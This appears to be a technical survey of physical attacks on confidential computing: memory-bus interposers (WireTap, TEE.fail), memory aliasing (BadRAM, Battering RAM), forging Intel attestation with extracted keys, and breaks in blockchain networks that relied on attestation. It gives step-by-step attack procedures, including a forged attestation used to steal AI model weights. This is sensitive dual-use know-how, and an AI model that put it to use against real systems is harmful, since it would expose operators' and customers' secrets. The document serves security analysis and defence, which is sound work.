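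TEE.fail extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), the per-processor Intel key that certifies the keys used to sign SGX and TDX quotes, by observing a single signing operation. The PCK is one level above the key that WireTap extracted, so its holder can create new quote-signing keys at will. The equipment again cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail's Intel experiments used fifth-generation Xeon processors, but Intel lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

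Accounts of how long TEE.fail takes conflict. Schneier relays one that calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes. They may be counting different stages of the attack. Even the longer figure is a third of WireTap's time. The poster by Chuang and colleagues gives no duration, so the single signing operation is the more reliable measure of effort.

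| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors attacked | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon; AMD Zen 5 EPYC |
| Target | Key of Intel's quoting enclave | Intel's PCK; signing keys inside an AMD CVM |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Within 45 minutes | 3 or 15 minutes, in conflicting accounts |
| Result | Attestation key of a fully trusted SGX machine | PCK of a fully trusted Intel machine, from one signing; OpenSSL keys on AMD despite Ciphertext Hiding |

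Rewriting Intel's two attestation enclaves to leak less would not fix the problem, because application enclaves can also leak keys. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX enclaves. They could have used a stolen PCK to forge an attestation and join the network, but instead they used the interposer to extract a private key from the application's own enclave.

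That key was for ECDH, which two parties use to agree on a shared encryption key. The private key in ECDH is the number that multiplies a curve point, so an attacker who recovers the multiplier has the key without further algebra. The researchers used this key to obtain the master key that all of the network's validators share. The attack did not involve Intel's own enclaves. Every application that does similar arithmetic in an enclave would need its own fix.

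### Ciphertext Hiding on AMD processors

Ciphertext-reading attacks on AMD machines were known well before anyone attached an interposer to one. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on software defences, gives two conditions for them: the processor encrypts memory deterministically, and the hypervisor can read the encrypted memory. Earlier SEV-SNP processors met both. A hostile hypervisor could not decrypt a virtual machine's memory, but it could read the ciphertext repeatedly, pause the machine between readings, and detect which blocks had changed. This required no special equipment or physical access.

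Asad and colleagues cite two earlier papers that exploited this access. *CipherLeaks* (2021) used it to break constant-time cryptography on SEV, and *Relocate-Vote* (2025) found a new way to exploit it. AMD at first asked programmers to deal with the problem, and in 2022 published guidance on writing software that reveals less through its ciphertext. Its Zen 5 server processors offer a hardware remedy called Ciphertext Hiding.

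Ciphertext Hiding removes the hypervisor's read access, the second condition in *Obelix*, but not an interposer's. Chuang and colleagues showed this on a Zen 5 EPYC processor by extracting ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time signing code while it ran in a CVM. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on attacks against older AMD processors, also describes TEE.fail as a bypass of Ciphertext Hiding.

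AMD gives each virtual machine a separate encryption key, so the attacker cannot prepare a dictionary in another one. This makes little difference for some variables. Suppose the signing code writes a flag to the same address at every step, and the flag is 0 or 1 depending on the next bit of the nonce. If the rest of the block stays the same, the attacker sees only two different ciphertexts. The attacker doesn't know which one stands for 1, but can try both assignments. This produces two candidate nonces, and only the correct one yields a private key that matches the public key.

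Chuang and colleagues' result is narrower on AMD than on Intel. On AMD, they extracted keys belonging to software inside the CVM, but they do not report extracting the key that signs attestation reports. The AMD Secure Processor handles that key outside the virtual machine's memory, so an attacker with this method alone can't forge an AMD report.

In the exchange from the first section, the customer encrypts the key to the model weights with a public key that the CVM has just generated, and the CVM keeps the matching private key in its memory. An attacker who extracted that private key could decrypt the weights even though the attestation was genuine and the measurement was correct. The researchers did not demonstrate this exact theft; they extracted signing keys on AMD and a key-agreement key on SGX. But the arithmetic is closely related, so it would be unwise to rely on the difference for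 protection.

### How the cost fell from $170,000 to under $1,000

Operators of TEE-based services had often dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises that needed expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues found this argument in the documents of several blockchain projects, and published prices seemed to support it. The usual estimate for a setup that can record a memory bus was about $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues trace to the 2020 paper by Lee and colleagues.

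In that work, Lee and colleagues attached an interposer to a production machine with an SGX-capable Intel processor and DDR4 memory. Because they were recording addresses, they needed long traces of the enclave's activity. They filtered out irrelevant requests and compared the noisy remainder with a prepared list of the access patterns that different secrets produce. They demonstrated the attack on a spell-checker and on Memcached, a program that keeps frequently requested data in memory. The paper showed that someone could spy on an enclave through the bus, but it left the impression that few people could afford the attack.

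The 2025 teams paid less than a hundredth as much, mainly because they needed less capable equipment. They used software on the victim machine to do much of what a 2020 attacker would have had to buy hardware for. The expensive part of a setup is a logic analyser, an instrument that records many electrical signals at once, that can follow modern memory at full speed. Max He reports that the researchers slowed the memory down until older analysers, which they bought second-hand, could keep up. They also needed only brief recordings from a single channel, because they controlled where the target data went and when it crossed the bus.

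The $1,000 figure covers the interposer and the recording equipment, but not the server, which an owner already has, or the skill and time needed to make everything work together. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build the device with simple soldering tools, which is plausible. It is less clear that hobbyists could also modify the kernel and analyze the signing code. But later attackers can copy that software work, so the research needed to develop the attack is a poor guide to what they will have to spend.

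(Battering RAM's board was cheaper still, because it redirects signals and does not need an instrument to record them.)

The WireTap researchers suggested that faster memory buses would make the attack harder, according to SecurityWeek. If a processor blocked SGX from running on slowed-down memory, attackers would have to buy better instruments. This would restore some of the attack's former cost, but instruments get cheaper on the second-hand market every year, and a server processor may stay in service for a decade.

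The team also proposed encrypting the signature inside the quote. Without s, an attacker who has learned k still has an equation with two unknowns. But only someone with the decryption key could then check the signature, which would not suit a blockchain where every participant wants to verify every other. Encryption of the signature would also not protect ECDH keys like the one from Secret Network.

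### What the attacker needs besides the interposer

The interposer alone would record a lot of ciphertext that reveals very little. Both attacks also require control of the operating system, as Schneier and CyberInsider point out for TEE.fail, because the attacker has to place the target data, pause the enclave and clear the cache. The server's owner already has this control. The attacker must also install the device in a memory slot, which on an ordinary server requires a shutdown that someone in a well-run data centre might question.

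These demands are still modest for a hardware attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* concludes that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's operation, for example through its power supply, to make it skip a check or miscalculate. During WireTap and TEE.fail, the processor works normally and the attacker can take as many readings as necessary.

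The TEE.fail researchers knew of no use of their attack in the wild when they published it. CyberInsider reports that they had notified Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the operators of the affected services between April and August 2025, which gave defenders some months' warning. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has used the attack. Recording the bus triggers no error inside the processor, and the remote user would see valid attestations before, during and after the theft. An owner who has extracted a key can also remove the interposer, reinstall the original kernel and return the server to normal use.

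Because the device only reads the memory bus, the attacker cannot use it to change the victim's program or data, or to make memory return an old value. Everything the attacker gains comes from secrets that the software handles in recognisable pieces. Careful programming can reduce this leakage one application at a time, but it does not give the same protection against an interposer that also changes the signals.

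## Replaying encrypted memory: BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM and Battering RAM both make two addresses refer to the same physical memory cells, a technique called memory aliasing. The attacker uses the second address to copy ciphertext out of protected memory and later put it back, without having to decrypt it. The processor then decrypts the old ciphertext and passes the result to the program as current data.

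### Two addresses for one cell

A memory module with eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, needs three address bits to select one. Address 5, for example, is 101 in binary. If the server's settings wrongly list the module as having sixteen cells, the processor sends four bits. The module ignores the extra bit, so addresses 5 (0101) and 13 (1101) both lead to cell 5.

The processor treats these as unrelated addresses and checks permission for each one separately. Suppose a customer's virtual machine on an AMD server owns address 5, while address 13 belongs to the hypervisor as ordinary memory. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to address 5 but allows it to write to address 13, which changes cell 5 all the same. A replay then takes five steps:

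1. The virtual machine writes an account balance of 100 to address 5. The encryption engine turns it into ciphertext X, which goes into cell 5.
2. The hypervisor reads address 13 and keeps a copy of X. It has marked address 13 as unencrypted memory, so the processor returns the stored bits unchanged.
3. The virtual machine writes a new balance of 20 to address 5, and cell 5 now holds ciphertext Y.
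4. The hypervisor writes X to address 13, which overwrites Y.
5. The virtual machine reads address 5. The engine decrypts X with the correct key and the correct address, and returns 100.

The last step works because AES-XTS provides no freshness, so nothing stored in cell 5 shows whether X is the latest value or an older one.

The attacker can replay only values that the virtual machine previously stored at the same address, though for some data a single old value is enough. Ciphertext from another address, or from a virtual machine with a different key, decrypts to garbage.

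### A module that misreports its size

Every memory module carries a small chip that stores its size, speed and serial number. When a server starts, its firmware reads this chip and sets up the memory controller to match. Nothing authenticates the stored data. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed this data so that a module reported twice its real size, which makes the processor use one address bit too many, as in the example. Their equipment cost about $10.

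The attacker needs administrator control of the server and one-time physical access to one of its memory modules. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, suggests that a cloud provider's employee could alter the module, or someone in the supply chain could do so before it reaches the data centre. The altered module contains no extra hardware, and once it is in the server, the attacker can do the rest remotely.

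Most manufacturers write-protect the size information, and removing the protection requires physical access. However, the BadRAM team found two Corsair DDR4 models without this protection, which could allow an attack from software alone. These were PC modules that did not fit the team's test servers. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* describes how researchers later used modules that misreport their size to attack Windows PCs. Corsair has since given owners a way to turn on write protection.

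On AMD servers, aliasing also exposes the table in which the processor records who owns each page. The table is in ordinary memory, and Wilke reports that AMD does not encrypt it. An attacker can therefore edit it through an alias and then swap two of a virtual machine's pages without causing a fault. Researchers had used such swaps against earlier versions of SEV to decrypt memory and run their own code, with the help of a service inside the virtual machine. AMD developed SEV-SNP in response. The BadRAM team demonstrated the swap but did not repeat the older attacks.

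### How an altered virtual machine passes attestation

The team's most serious result was a replay of the launch measurement, the hash that tells a customer which software a virtual machine started with. The AMD Secure Processor updates this hash as each part of the image loads, and keeps it in a page of ordinary memory until loading ends. It encrypts the page with a key of its own. Every virtual machine gets a fresh memory key, but the Secure Processor's key stays the same until the server restarts. The hypervisor also chooses which physical page the Secure Processor uses. This is enough for a replay:

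1. The operator starts the customer's genuine image, copies the encrypted measurement through an alias, and shuts the virtual machine down.
2. The operator starts an altered image that contains a backdoor, and gives the Secure Processor the same physical page as before.
3. The Secure Processor measures the altered image and stores the result. The operator replaces it with the ciphertext from the first start.
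4. The Secure Processor decrypts the page and finds the measurement of the genuine image. It includes this measurement in every report that the altered virtual machine requests.

An operator who has the image can run it any number of times, so the customer takes no part in the first start and cannot know about it. AMD also lets customers supply the expected measurement in advance, so that the Secure Processor runs only a virtual machine that matches. The operator gets past this check by restoring the old measurement before the comparison.

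A genuine AMD Secure Processor signs the report, so the signature and certificate chain are valid and only the measurement is wrong. The operator never obtains AMD's signing key.

The team carried out the whole attack on a server with a third-generation EPYC processor, using one altered DDR4 module. The customer's disk was encrypted, and a small start-up program received the disk key after attestation. The team added a backdoor to this program that passed the key to the hypervisor. With the key, an operator can read and change everything on the disk. The customer can't inspect the start-up program once the main system is running, because it is no longer accessible. A customer who released the key to a set of model weights based on such an attestation report would expose the weights to the operator in the same way.

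### Checks for aliases at start-up

Intel's servers resisted BadRAM because Intel had prepared for aliasing. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In outside-in aliasing, an address in ordinary memory maps to cells that an enclave uses. The ownership bit on each cache line stops ordinary software from reading the line, and if an enclave detects that ordinary software has overwritten one of its lines, the processor disables SGX.

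In inside-in aliasing, both addresses lie in protected memory. The ownership bit does not help because it marks a line as protected without identifying the enclave it belongs to. Intel therefore runs trusted code at start-up that searches protected memory for aliases before SGX can be used.

Wilke describes tests of both defences. On an SGX server with altered modules, the team first kept the protected region small enough that no two protected addresses shared a cell. Enclaves ran normally, and reading their memory through an alias returned only zeros. When the team enlarged the region so that it contained aliases, the server failed to start. A newer server with TDX started, but neither TDX nor SGX worked on it.

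AMD had no such check. The researchers notified AMD in February 2024, and it responded with a firmware update that checks the memory configuration at start-up. They published the attack that December.

A start-up check can only detect aliases that exist when it runs. When De Meulemeester and colleagues presented BadRAM in May 2025, their slide on Intel's alias check included the note "TOCTOU?". This stands for "time of check to time of use", a type of flaw that lets an attacker change something after a system checks it but before the system relies on it.

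### Creating the alias after the check

Battering RAM creates its aliases after the start-up check has finished. It uses a custom-built interposer that passes every signal through unchanged while the server starts, and can later change the signal on an address line when the attacker chooses. Suppose the module really has sixteen cells. The check correctly finds that addresses 5 and 13 lead to different cells. If the interposer then holds the highest address bit at zero, requests for address 13 go to cell 5. Once the attacker turns the interposer off, they go to cell 13 again.

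With this $50 device, De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) could again make an altered virtual machine attest as the original on AMD servers with the latest firmware, and leave a lasting backdoor in it. Repeating the alias check while the server runs would probably not prevent the attack, because an attacker could turn the interposer off during each check.

### Reading another enclave's memory

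The result on server SGX went further: the attacker could read and write an enclave's data in plaintext, because all enclaves on a machine share one memory key. In simplified form, the attack relies on two properties of the encryption.

The first is that an attacker can use one enclave to copy another's ciphertext. Suppose the victim's enclave keeps a secret at address 5, and the attacker runs an enclave that owns address 13. With the alias on, the attacker's enclave reads the victim's ciphertext through address 13. The ownership bit doesn't prevent this, since both addresses belong to enclaves. The engine decrypts the ciphertext using the mask for address 13, which is wrong, so the enclave receives garbage. But if the enclave later writes the same garbage to address 13, the engine applies the same mask and recreates the victim's ciphertext exactly. The attacker can therefore save the ciphertext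 and restore it later, but can't yet read the secret.

Because the enclaves share a key, the attacker can then read the secret through an enclave of their own. After the victim's enclave gives up address 5, the attacker uses the operating system to assign that address to their enclave and restores the saved ciphertext in cell 5. When the attacker's enclave reads address 5, the key and the mask are both correct, so the engine returns the secret. The attacker can also insert chosen data into the victim's memory by encrypting it at address 5 and restoring the ciphertext there when the victim's enclave is using the address.

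De Meulemeester and colleagues describe this as the first successful attack on the memory that server SGX encrypts with a single key. They used it to extract the machine's provisioning key, which SGX relies on for remote attestation. The same method would not decrypt a virtual machine's memory under SEV-SNP, because the attacker's virtual machine would have a different key.

### Which systems allowed what

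The first three results columns in the table come from the BadRAM paper. The last column lists the results the Battering RAM team announced in the summary of its conference talk, and a dash means the summary gives no result.

| System | Read ciphertext | Alter ciphertext | Replay ciphertext | With Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Yes | False attestation despite updated firmware |
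| Client SGX | Yes | No | No | – |
| Server SGX | No | No | No | Plaintext reading and writing |
| TDX | No | No | No | – |

Client SGX has no alias check, so BadRAM could read an enclave's ciphertext on a small PC. The integrity tree prevented it from altering or replaying the ciphertext. But the version counters change the ciphertext at every write, so an attacker who compares two copies can see where the enclave has written. In a test with an enclave that wrote to random places within a 4,096-byte page, BadRAM identified the correct 64-byte line each time.

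Lee and colleagues used a far more expensive interposer setup that could also detect which addresses an enclave read. Aliasing can't detect these reads because they leave the ciphertext unchanged.

Server SGX and SEV-SNP have similar encryption, but they fared differently under BadRAM because of Intel's ownership bit and alias check. Battering RAM bypassed both protections, and SGX's single encryption key then made it the weaker of the two.

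TDX combines several defenses. The alias check appears to cover all of the server's memory, each virtual machine has its own key, and operators can turn on the authentication code. The processor computes this code partly from the address, so ciphertext an attacker restored through address 13 would fail authentication when read through address 5. TDX runs on servers with DDR5 memory, which the team's interposer does not fit, so the dash for TDX is not evidence that it withstood Battering RAM.

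Wilke also considers Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a design for confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. No hardware was available to test, but the design's recommended encryption does not protect integrity or freshness, so it would probably need an alias check too.

### Whether the attack can move to DDR5

BadRAM's method of misreporting a module's size works on both DDR4 and DDR5, though the vendors' start-up checks now block it. Battering RAM works only on DDR4, where most address bits have their own wire, so a simple switch can hold one address bit at a fixed value while commands pass through normally. DDR5 has fewer wires for commands and addresses, and each carries different bits in quick succession, so holding a wire at a fixed value would corrupt commands too. A DDR5 version of Battering RAM would have to change individual bits at exactly the right moments, on a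 faster bus.

*REFault* (2025) describes a similar device, a low-cost interposer that alters DDR5 commands while an ordinary computer is running. Researchers built it to study Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows, and used it to suppress the commands that refresh the cells. They worked with PC modules, which have simpler electronics than server modules, and blocking a command is probably easier than redirecting chosen addresses. Still, their work shows that changing DDR5 signals in a running machine doesn't require a large budget.

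As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that uses a DDR5 interposer to alias a TEE's memory. TU Graz's announcement of Van Bulck's May 2026 talk, *Past the Perimeter*, covers BadRAM and Battering RAM but does not mention a DDR5 device. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers think a more advanced interposer might extend the attack to DDR5. This seems likely, because DDR5 makes the signals harder to change but does not add freshness to the encryption.

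### Active and passive attacks compared

Battering RAM needs cheaper equipment than WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the interposers in the two attacks. The Battering RAM researchers say that WireTap relies on expensive commercial equipment, although the WireTap team reports spending under $1,000. They may have been thinking of new logic analysers, while the WireTap team bought old ones. For an attacker who wants a valuable AI model, the difference between $50 and $1,000 hardly matters.

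WireTap and TEE.fail recover only secrets that software handles in recognisable pieces. Battering RAM does not have this limit on server SGX, because the attacker's enclave decrypts whatever the victim stored. It can also change a program's data, but it works only on older servers, while TEE.fail works on current ones.

Like WireTap and TEE.fail, Battering RAM requires control of the system software and an interposer that stays in place throughout the attack. BadRAM needed only one brief period of physical access, so it was better suited to a dishonest technician until the start-up checks blocked it. A machine's owner can meet the requirements of any of these attacks.

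Intel's authentication code can catch an active attacker but not a passive one. However, an attacker who owns the machine also operates it, and would have to enable the code against their own interest.

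## How a stolen key forges CPU attestation

An attacker who has extracted the right Intel key no longer needs the interposer. They can sign quotes on any computer, even one without a TEE, and relying parties will accept those quotes as coming from a genuine Intel processor. How much the attacker can claim in a forged quote depends on which key in Intel's certificate chain they hold. AMD signs its reports differently, and no published attack has extracted its signing key from the memory bus.

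### Intel's chain from the root to the quote

The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) is a private signing key that the processor recomputes from its own secrets whenever an enclave needs it. Intel defines it as unique to one processor package or platform, and to the security versions of the hardware and of the enclave that uses it. These versions make up the machine's patch level. Raising the patch level gives the machine a new PCK, and Intel issues a separate certificate for each one.

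Two enclaves written by Intel connect the PCK to the customer's quote. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe the sequence for TDX:

1. The Quoting Enclave generates a key pair, the attestation key. (SGX and TDX have separate versions of this enclave.)
2. The Quoting Enclave produces a local report, which contains its own identity and a hash of the new public key. Other enclaves on the same machine can check this report, but a remote customer cannot.
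3. The Provisioning Certification Enclave checks the local report, derives the PCK and signs the report with it. The signature serves as a certificate for the attestation key.
4. When a customer asks for an attestation, the hardware reports on the customer's TEE, and the Quoting Enclave signs that report with the attestation key. The result is the quote.

Besides the signed report, a TDX quote contains the attestation key's certificate and the PCK certificate, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of whom cloud customers have to trust when they use CVMs. The relying party checks the links in order, from Intel's root certificate down:

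| Key | Where it is | What it signs | Attack that took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's root key | At Intel | Certificates for Intel's issuing authorities | None |
| Issuing authority's key | At Intel | PCK certificates | None |
| PCK | Provisioning Certification Enclave | The attestation key's certificate | TEE.fail |
| Attestation key | Quoting Enclave | Quotes | WireTap |

The two upper keys are never on a customer's server, but the two lower keys belong to enclaves that sign in the server's main memory, which an interposer can access.

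### What each stolen key allows

WireTap extracted the attestation key of an SGX Quoting Enclave. That key already had a valid certificate, so its holder could sign a quote for any enclave, including one that had never existed. The certificate ties the key to the SGX version of the Quoting Enclave. A relying party that wants a TDX quote expects a key from the TDX version, so it would reject WireTap's key.

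TEE.fail extracted the PCK, which removes this restriction. Chuang and colleagues used it to sign attestation keys that no Quoting Enclave had generated. The relying party is supposed to catch such keys by checking the Quoting Enclave's identity. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) explains that Intel publishes the identity of its current Quoting Enclave, including the measurement of its code, and the relying party compares this with the identity in the attestation key's certificate. A forger can pass this check because the published identity is public and can be copied. They generate a key pair on a laptop, copy Intel's published identity into a made-up local report, add the hash of their own public key, and sign the result with the stolen PCK.

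If the forger copies the identity of the TDX version instead, they get a key for TDX quotes, so a theft from one SGX enclave also breaks TDX. The CVM's own protections may all be working, but a remote customer can't tell, because the only evidence they receive is a quote that the forger could have written.

### Impossible measurements at the top trust level

The TEE.fail researchers published a forged TDX quote whose measurements were set to begin with 1337. A TDX measurement is a 384-bit hash, and nobody knows how to build a virtual machine image that hashes to a chosen pattern, so no real CVM could have produced this quote. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that it still verified as UpToDate, Intel's highest rating.

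A forged quote can be rated up to date because the rating concerns the platform, not the customer's software. Intel publishes a signed list of the patch levels it considers current, and the relying party checks two sets of version numbers against it. The first set comes from the PCK certificate, which Intel issued to a fully patched machine. The second describes the TDX firmware and comes from the body of the quote, where the forger can enter whatever numbers the list requires.

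Comparing the measurement with the expected value is a separate step, in which a careful customer would reject 1337. A forger who wanted to deceive someone would enter the expected measurement, which is seldom secret. Projects that want public trust often publish it so that anyone can check.

For the customer with the valuable AI model, a forged attestation would go like this:

1. The customer sends a fresh random number and asks for a quote.
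2. The operator starts an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory they can read, and generates a key pair.
3. The operator writes a report with the expected measurement, the customer's random number and the new public key, and signs it with a forged attestation key.
4. The customer checks the certificates, the patch level, the measurement and the random number, and finds everything in order.
5. The customer encrypts the key to the model weights with the public key from the report. The operator decrypts it and copies the weights.

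The random number does not stop an operator who can sign new quotes on demand. Chuang and colleagues state that a leaked key lets them sign forged attestation data on any CPU, so the operator doesn't need an Intel server.

The customer cannot detect the forgery by examining the quote more closely. A signature check uses only the public key, the message and the signature, and it succeeds if the signer used the matching private key, whether in an enclave or on a laptop. A valid quote therefore shows that its signer could use a PCK from a real Intel processor at a certain patch level, or an attestation key certified by such a PCK. To conclude anything more, the customer has to assume that the key never left the chip.

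### What the forger cannot change

A stolen key only works with its own certificate, because another processor's certificate has a different public key and the signature check would fail. The stolen key's certificate identifies the processor it came from. Rezabek and colleagues note that a TDX quote contains an identifier unique to the CPU, which Intel calls the PPID and which serves as a Chip ID.

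If an attacker uses one stolen key to forge attestation for a hundred fake servers, all hundred have the same Chip ID. A relying party that records Chip IDs could notice the repetition, but repetition alone is weak evidence because one server can legitimately host many CVMs. A relying party can also keep a list of approved processors and reject quotes from any others. Neither precaution catches an approved operator who extracts the key from an approved machine and uses it to fake a single server.

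Intel can also revoke a PCK. Intel says its certificate service publishes lists of revoked PCK certificates, and a relying party that checks them will reject quotes that depend on those keys. But someone first has to learn which key was stolen, and a careful forger would avoid an obviously fake measurement, such as 1337, that could reveal the theft.

Security updates only partly solve the problem. An update that raises the patch level gives the machine a new PCK that the thief does not know, and quotes made with the old key lose their top rating once Intel stops treating the old level as current. This would help against a technician who had only one chance to attach an interposer. But the machine's owner can repeat the attack after each update, because no update changes how the processor encrypts memory.

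Buyers of used processors have a related worry. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question posted to Intel's user forum, Elod points out that a thief could extract a key months or years before the processor reaches its data centre and use it later. The data centre's physical security cannot prevent a theft that happened before the processor arrived. Elod asks which recovery procedures Intel supports and whether they could be combined with a physical audit. In November 2025 the question had no replies.

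One possible response to a stolen key is an SGX factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that anyone who checks quotes against a current, operator-signed statement of ownership will then reject those forged under the old identity. Relying parties that check only Intel's certificates will still accept the forged quotes unless Intel also revokes the old certificates.

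### Why AMD's signing key stayed out of reach

The AMD Secure Processor signs attestation reports itself, instead of relying on two enclaves as Intel does. It signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), whose certificate chains to AMD's root key. Asad and colleagues describe how the main processor cores put a request in a mailbox and get back a finished report, but cannot read the Secure Processor's internal state. The signing key is not in main memory, so the bus carries no ciphertext from which an interposer could recover it.

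AMD also limits the damage if someone does steal a VCEK. The chip derives the key from a root seed, a secret fixed in its hardware, by hashing the seed again and again. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* sets out the method. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and a newer version gets a value that the chip has hashed fewer times. For version 4 the chip hashes the seed 251 times, and for version 3 it hashes it 252 times. Someone who has the version 4 value can hash it once more to get the value for version 3. Getting the value for version 5 would mean running the hash backwards, which is infeasible. (The real derivation repeats this for the start-up code, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode in turn.)

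If an operator installs an old, flawed version of the firmware and uses the flaw to steal its VCEK, the reports they forge will verify only as reports from that version. A customer who requires recent firmware will reject them. AMD's first two generations of SEV used a key that stayed the same across updates, so a thief who exploited old firmware could forge reports for every version.

As with Intel, the relying party can see which chip is involved, because the report includes a Chip ID. The relying party uses this ID and the firmware versions to fetch the right certificate from AMD. Cloud companies can have reports signed with their own key instead of the VCEK. AMD's chips receive that key over a channel that the VCEK protects, so an attacker who broke the VCEK could threaten the cloud company's key as well.

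With this design, the owner of an AMD server cannot use a passive interposer to forge reports for servers that do not exist. Every report has to come from a real Secure Processor, and normally describes a CVM that the processor started. But the owner can still steal keys that the CVM keeps in its memory, as Chuang and colleagues did on a recent AMD chip. An attacker who steals the private key that matches a public key in a genuine report can impersonate the CVM from another computer, and the report would still pass the customer's checks.

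The Secure Processor can also put a valid signature on a false statement if an attacker has tampered with the data it relies on, as in the launch-measurement replays of BadRAM and Battering RAM. Attackers can also target the Secure Processor directly. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes earlier work by Buhren and colleagues, who disturbed the chip's voltage at start-up so that it skipped a signature check and loaded their firmware. This let them extract the secrets behind AMD's attestation keys on chips from Zen 1 to Zen 3, the generation that includes the first SEV-SNP servers. The attack required opening the server's case.

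*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that recovers the root seed on EPYC Milan, the first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker can then forge attestation reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on an older flaw it had already disclosed.

A thief might not need to attack a chip if the vendor has a copy of its secrets. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain root key material for every processor they sell, and that a government could compel them to hand over the keys for a particular machine. The post says this is speculative. If it is right, keeping the key off the memory bus protects against the machine's owner but not against the vendor or a government that can compel it.

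### Networks that trusted a valid quote

The researchers tested the stolen keys on blockchain systems, where a forged quote is immediately worth money. Many of these networks give secrets or rewards to any node that presents a valid quote. The networks adopted TEEs so that users would not need to trust the operators, but server TEEs depend on a trustworthy operator to guard the hardware.

Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX enclaves, gives each new node the validators' shared master key after attestation. In WireTap, Seto and colleagues joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the key. Anyone with the key can decrypt contract data without running an enclave. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues got the master key without forging an attestation, so fixing attestation alone would not have protected the network. They put Secret's market value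 at $57 million.

Secret's operators responded by restricting who can join. Nodes hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud can now join without individual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they run there. Other nodes need a place on an approved list or a vote by the network's members. This keeps out a stranger with a forged quote, but an approved operator who controls their own hardware could still read the memory bus, and one dishonest validator is enough to expose the shared secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues more generally that having more operators run the same computation makes the results more reliable, because one honest operator can expose a wrong result, but makes a shared secret less safe, because each operator who holds it could leak it.

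BuilderNet helps assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks and handles millions of dollars each month. Its users rely on TDX to hide their unpublished transactions from the operator. An operator who could read them might see a large purchase coming, buy first, then sell at the higher price the purchase causes, which is called front-running. Chuang and colleagues showed, on a non-production instance, that a malicious operator with a forged attestation could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and front-run its users undetected.

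BuilderNet accepted only approved operators at approved network addresses, so a forger would have had to become an approved operator before attacking the live service. The attack still matters because BuilderNet was meant to protect users from approved operators too. Flashbots, a company that works on BuilderNet, acknowledges that an attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large cloud data centre or a garage, and has proposed adding proof that the machine is in a data centre.

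Both projects targeted Phala. WireTap attacked the Phala network, whose users trust SGX enclaves to keep contract data private. A forged worker could gain access to that data. TEE.fail attacked dstack, Phala's toolkit for running packaged applications under TDX with few code changes. Because every application that relied on dstack depended on the same attestation, a forged TDX quote defeated the protection of them all. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with a programming-notebook hosting service and a chatbot front end. Phala has since backed a scheme in which human witnesses confirm that a particular hosting company controls a particular machine.

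The other two networks in WireTap were Crust and Integritee. Crust pays operators to store files and relies on SGX enclaves to confirm that the files are there, so a forger could collect payment for storage they do not provide. Integritee processes private data in SGX enclaves away from the main blockchain, and a forger could read the data or report false results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists both among the networks that moved to other systems or added lists of approved participants. Of the four networks in WireTap, the paper specifies a test network only for Secret.

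A quote that passes verification on a test network should also pass on a live one, because Intel's certificates and verification rules are the same on both. But a live service may also restrict network addresses, require deposits or have staff who watch for odd behaviour, and the demonstrations on test systems did not measure how well a forger would get past these defences.

Some projects were exposed without being attacked themselves. Automata supplies software that checks Intel quotes on a blockchain, and other projects use it on 11 live networks. The TEE.fail researchers got a forged quote through its checks on a test network. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the TEE.fail paper names ElizaOS, Espresso and Puffer's UniFi as projects that lose their guarantees as a result. Several projects add their own controls to Automata's check. A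 list of approved measurements adds no protection against a forger, who can copy a measurement from the list. Restricting network addresses may keep the forger out, and a deposit that the network can confiscate makes cheating costly if someone detects it.

The WireTap researchers advised networks not to let arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or added restrictions.

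## How Nvidia GPU attestation works and why it could be borrowed

An operator who can forge TDX quotes can also get past Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking anything Nvidia made. A GPU's attestation report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but not the computer that contains it. The customer relies on the software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) to confirm that the attested GPU is the one doing the work. With a forged quote, the operator can pretend to be running that software and then present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer (a relayed attestation).

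### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the H100's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record what passed between the software and the GPU, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks.

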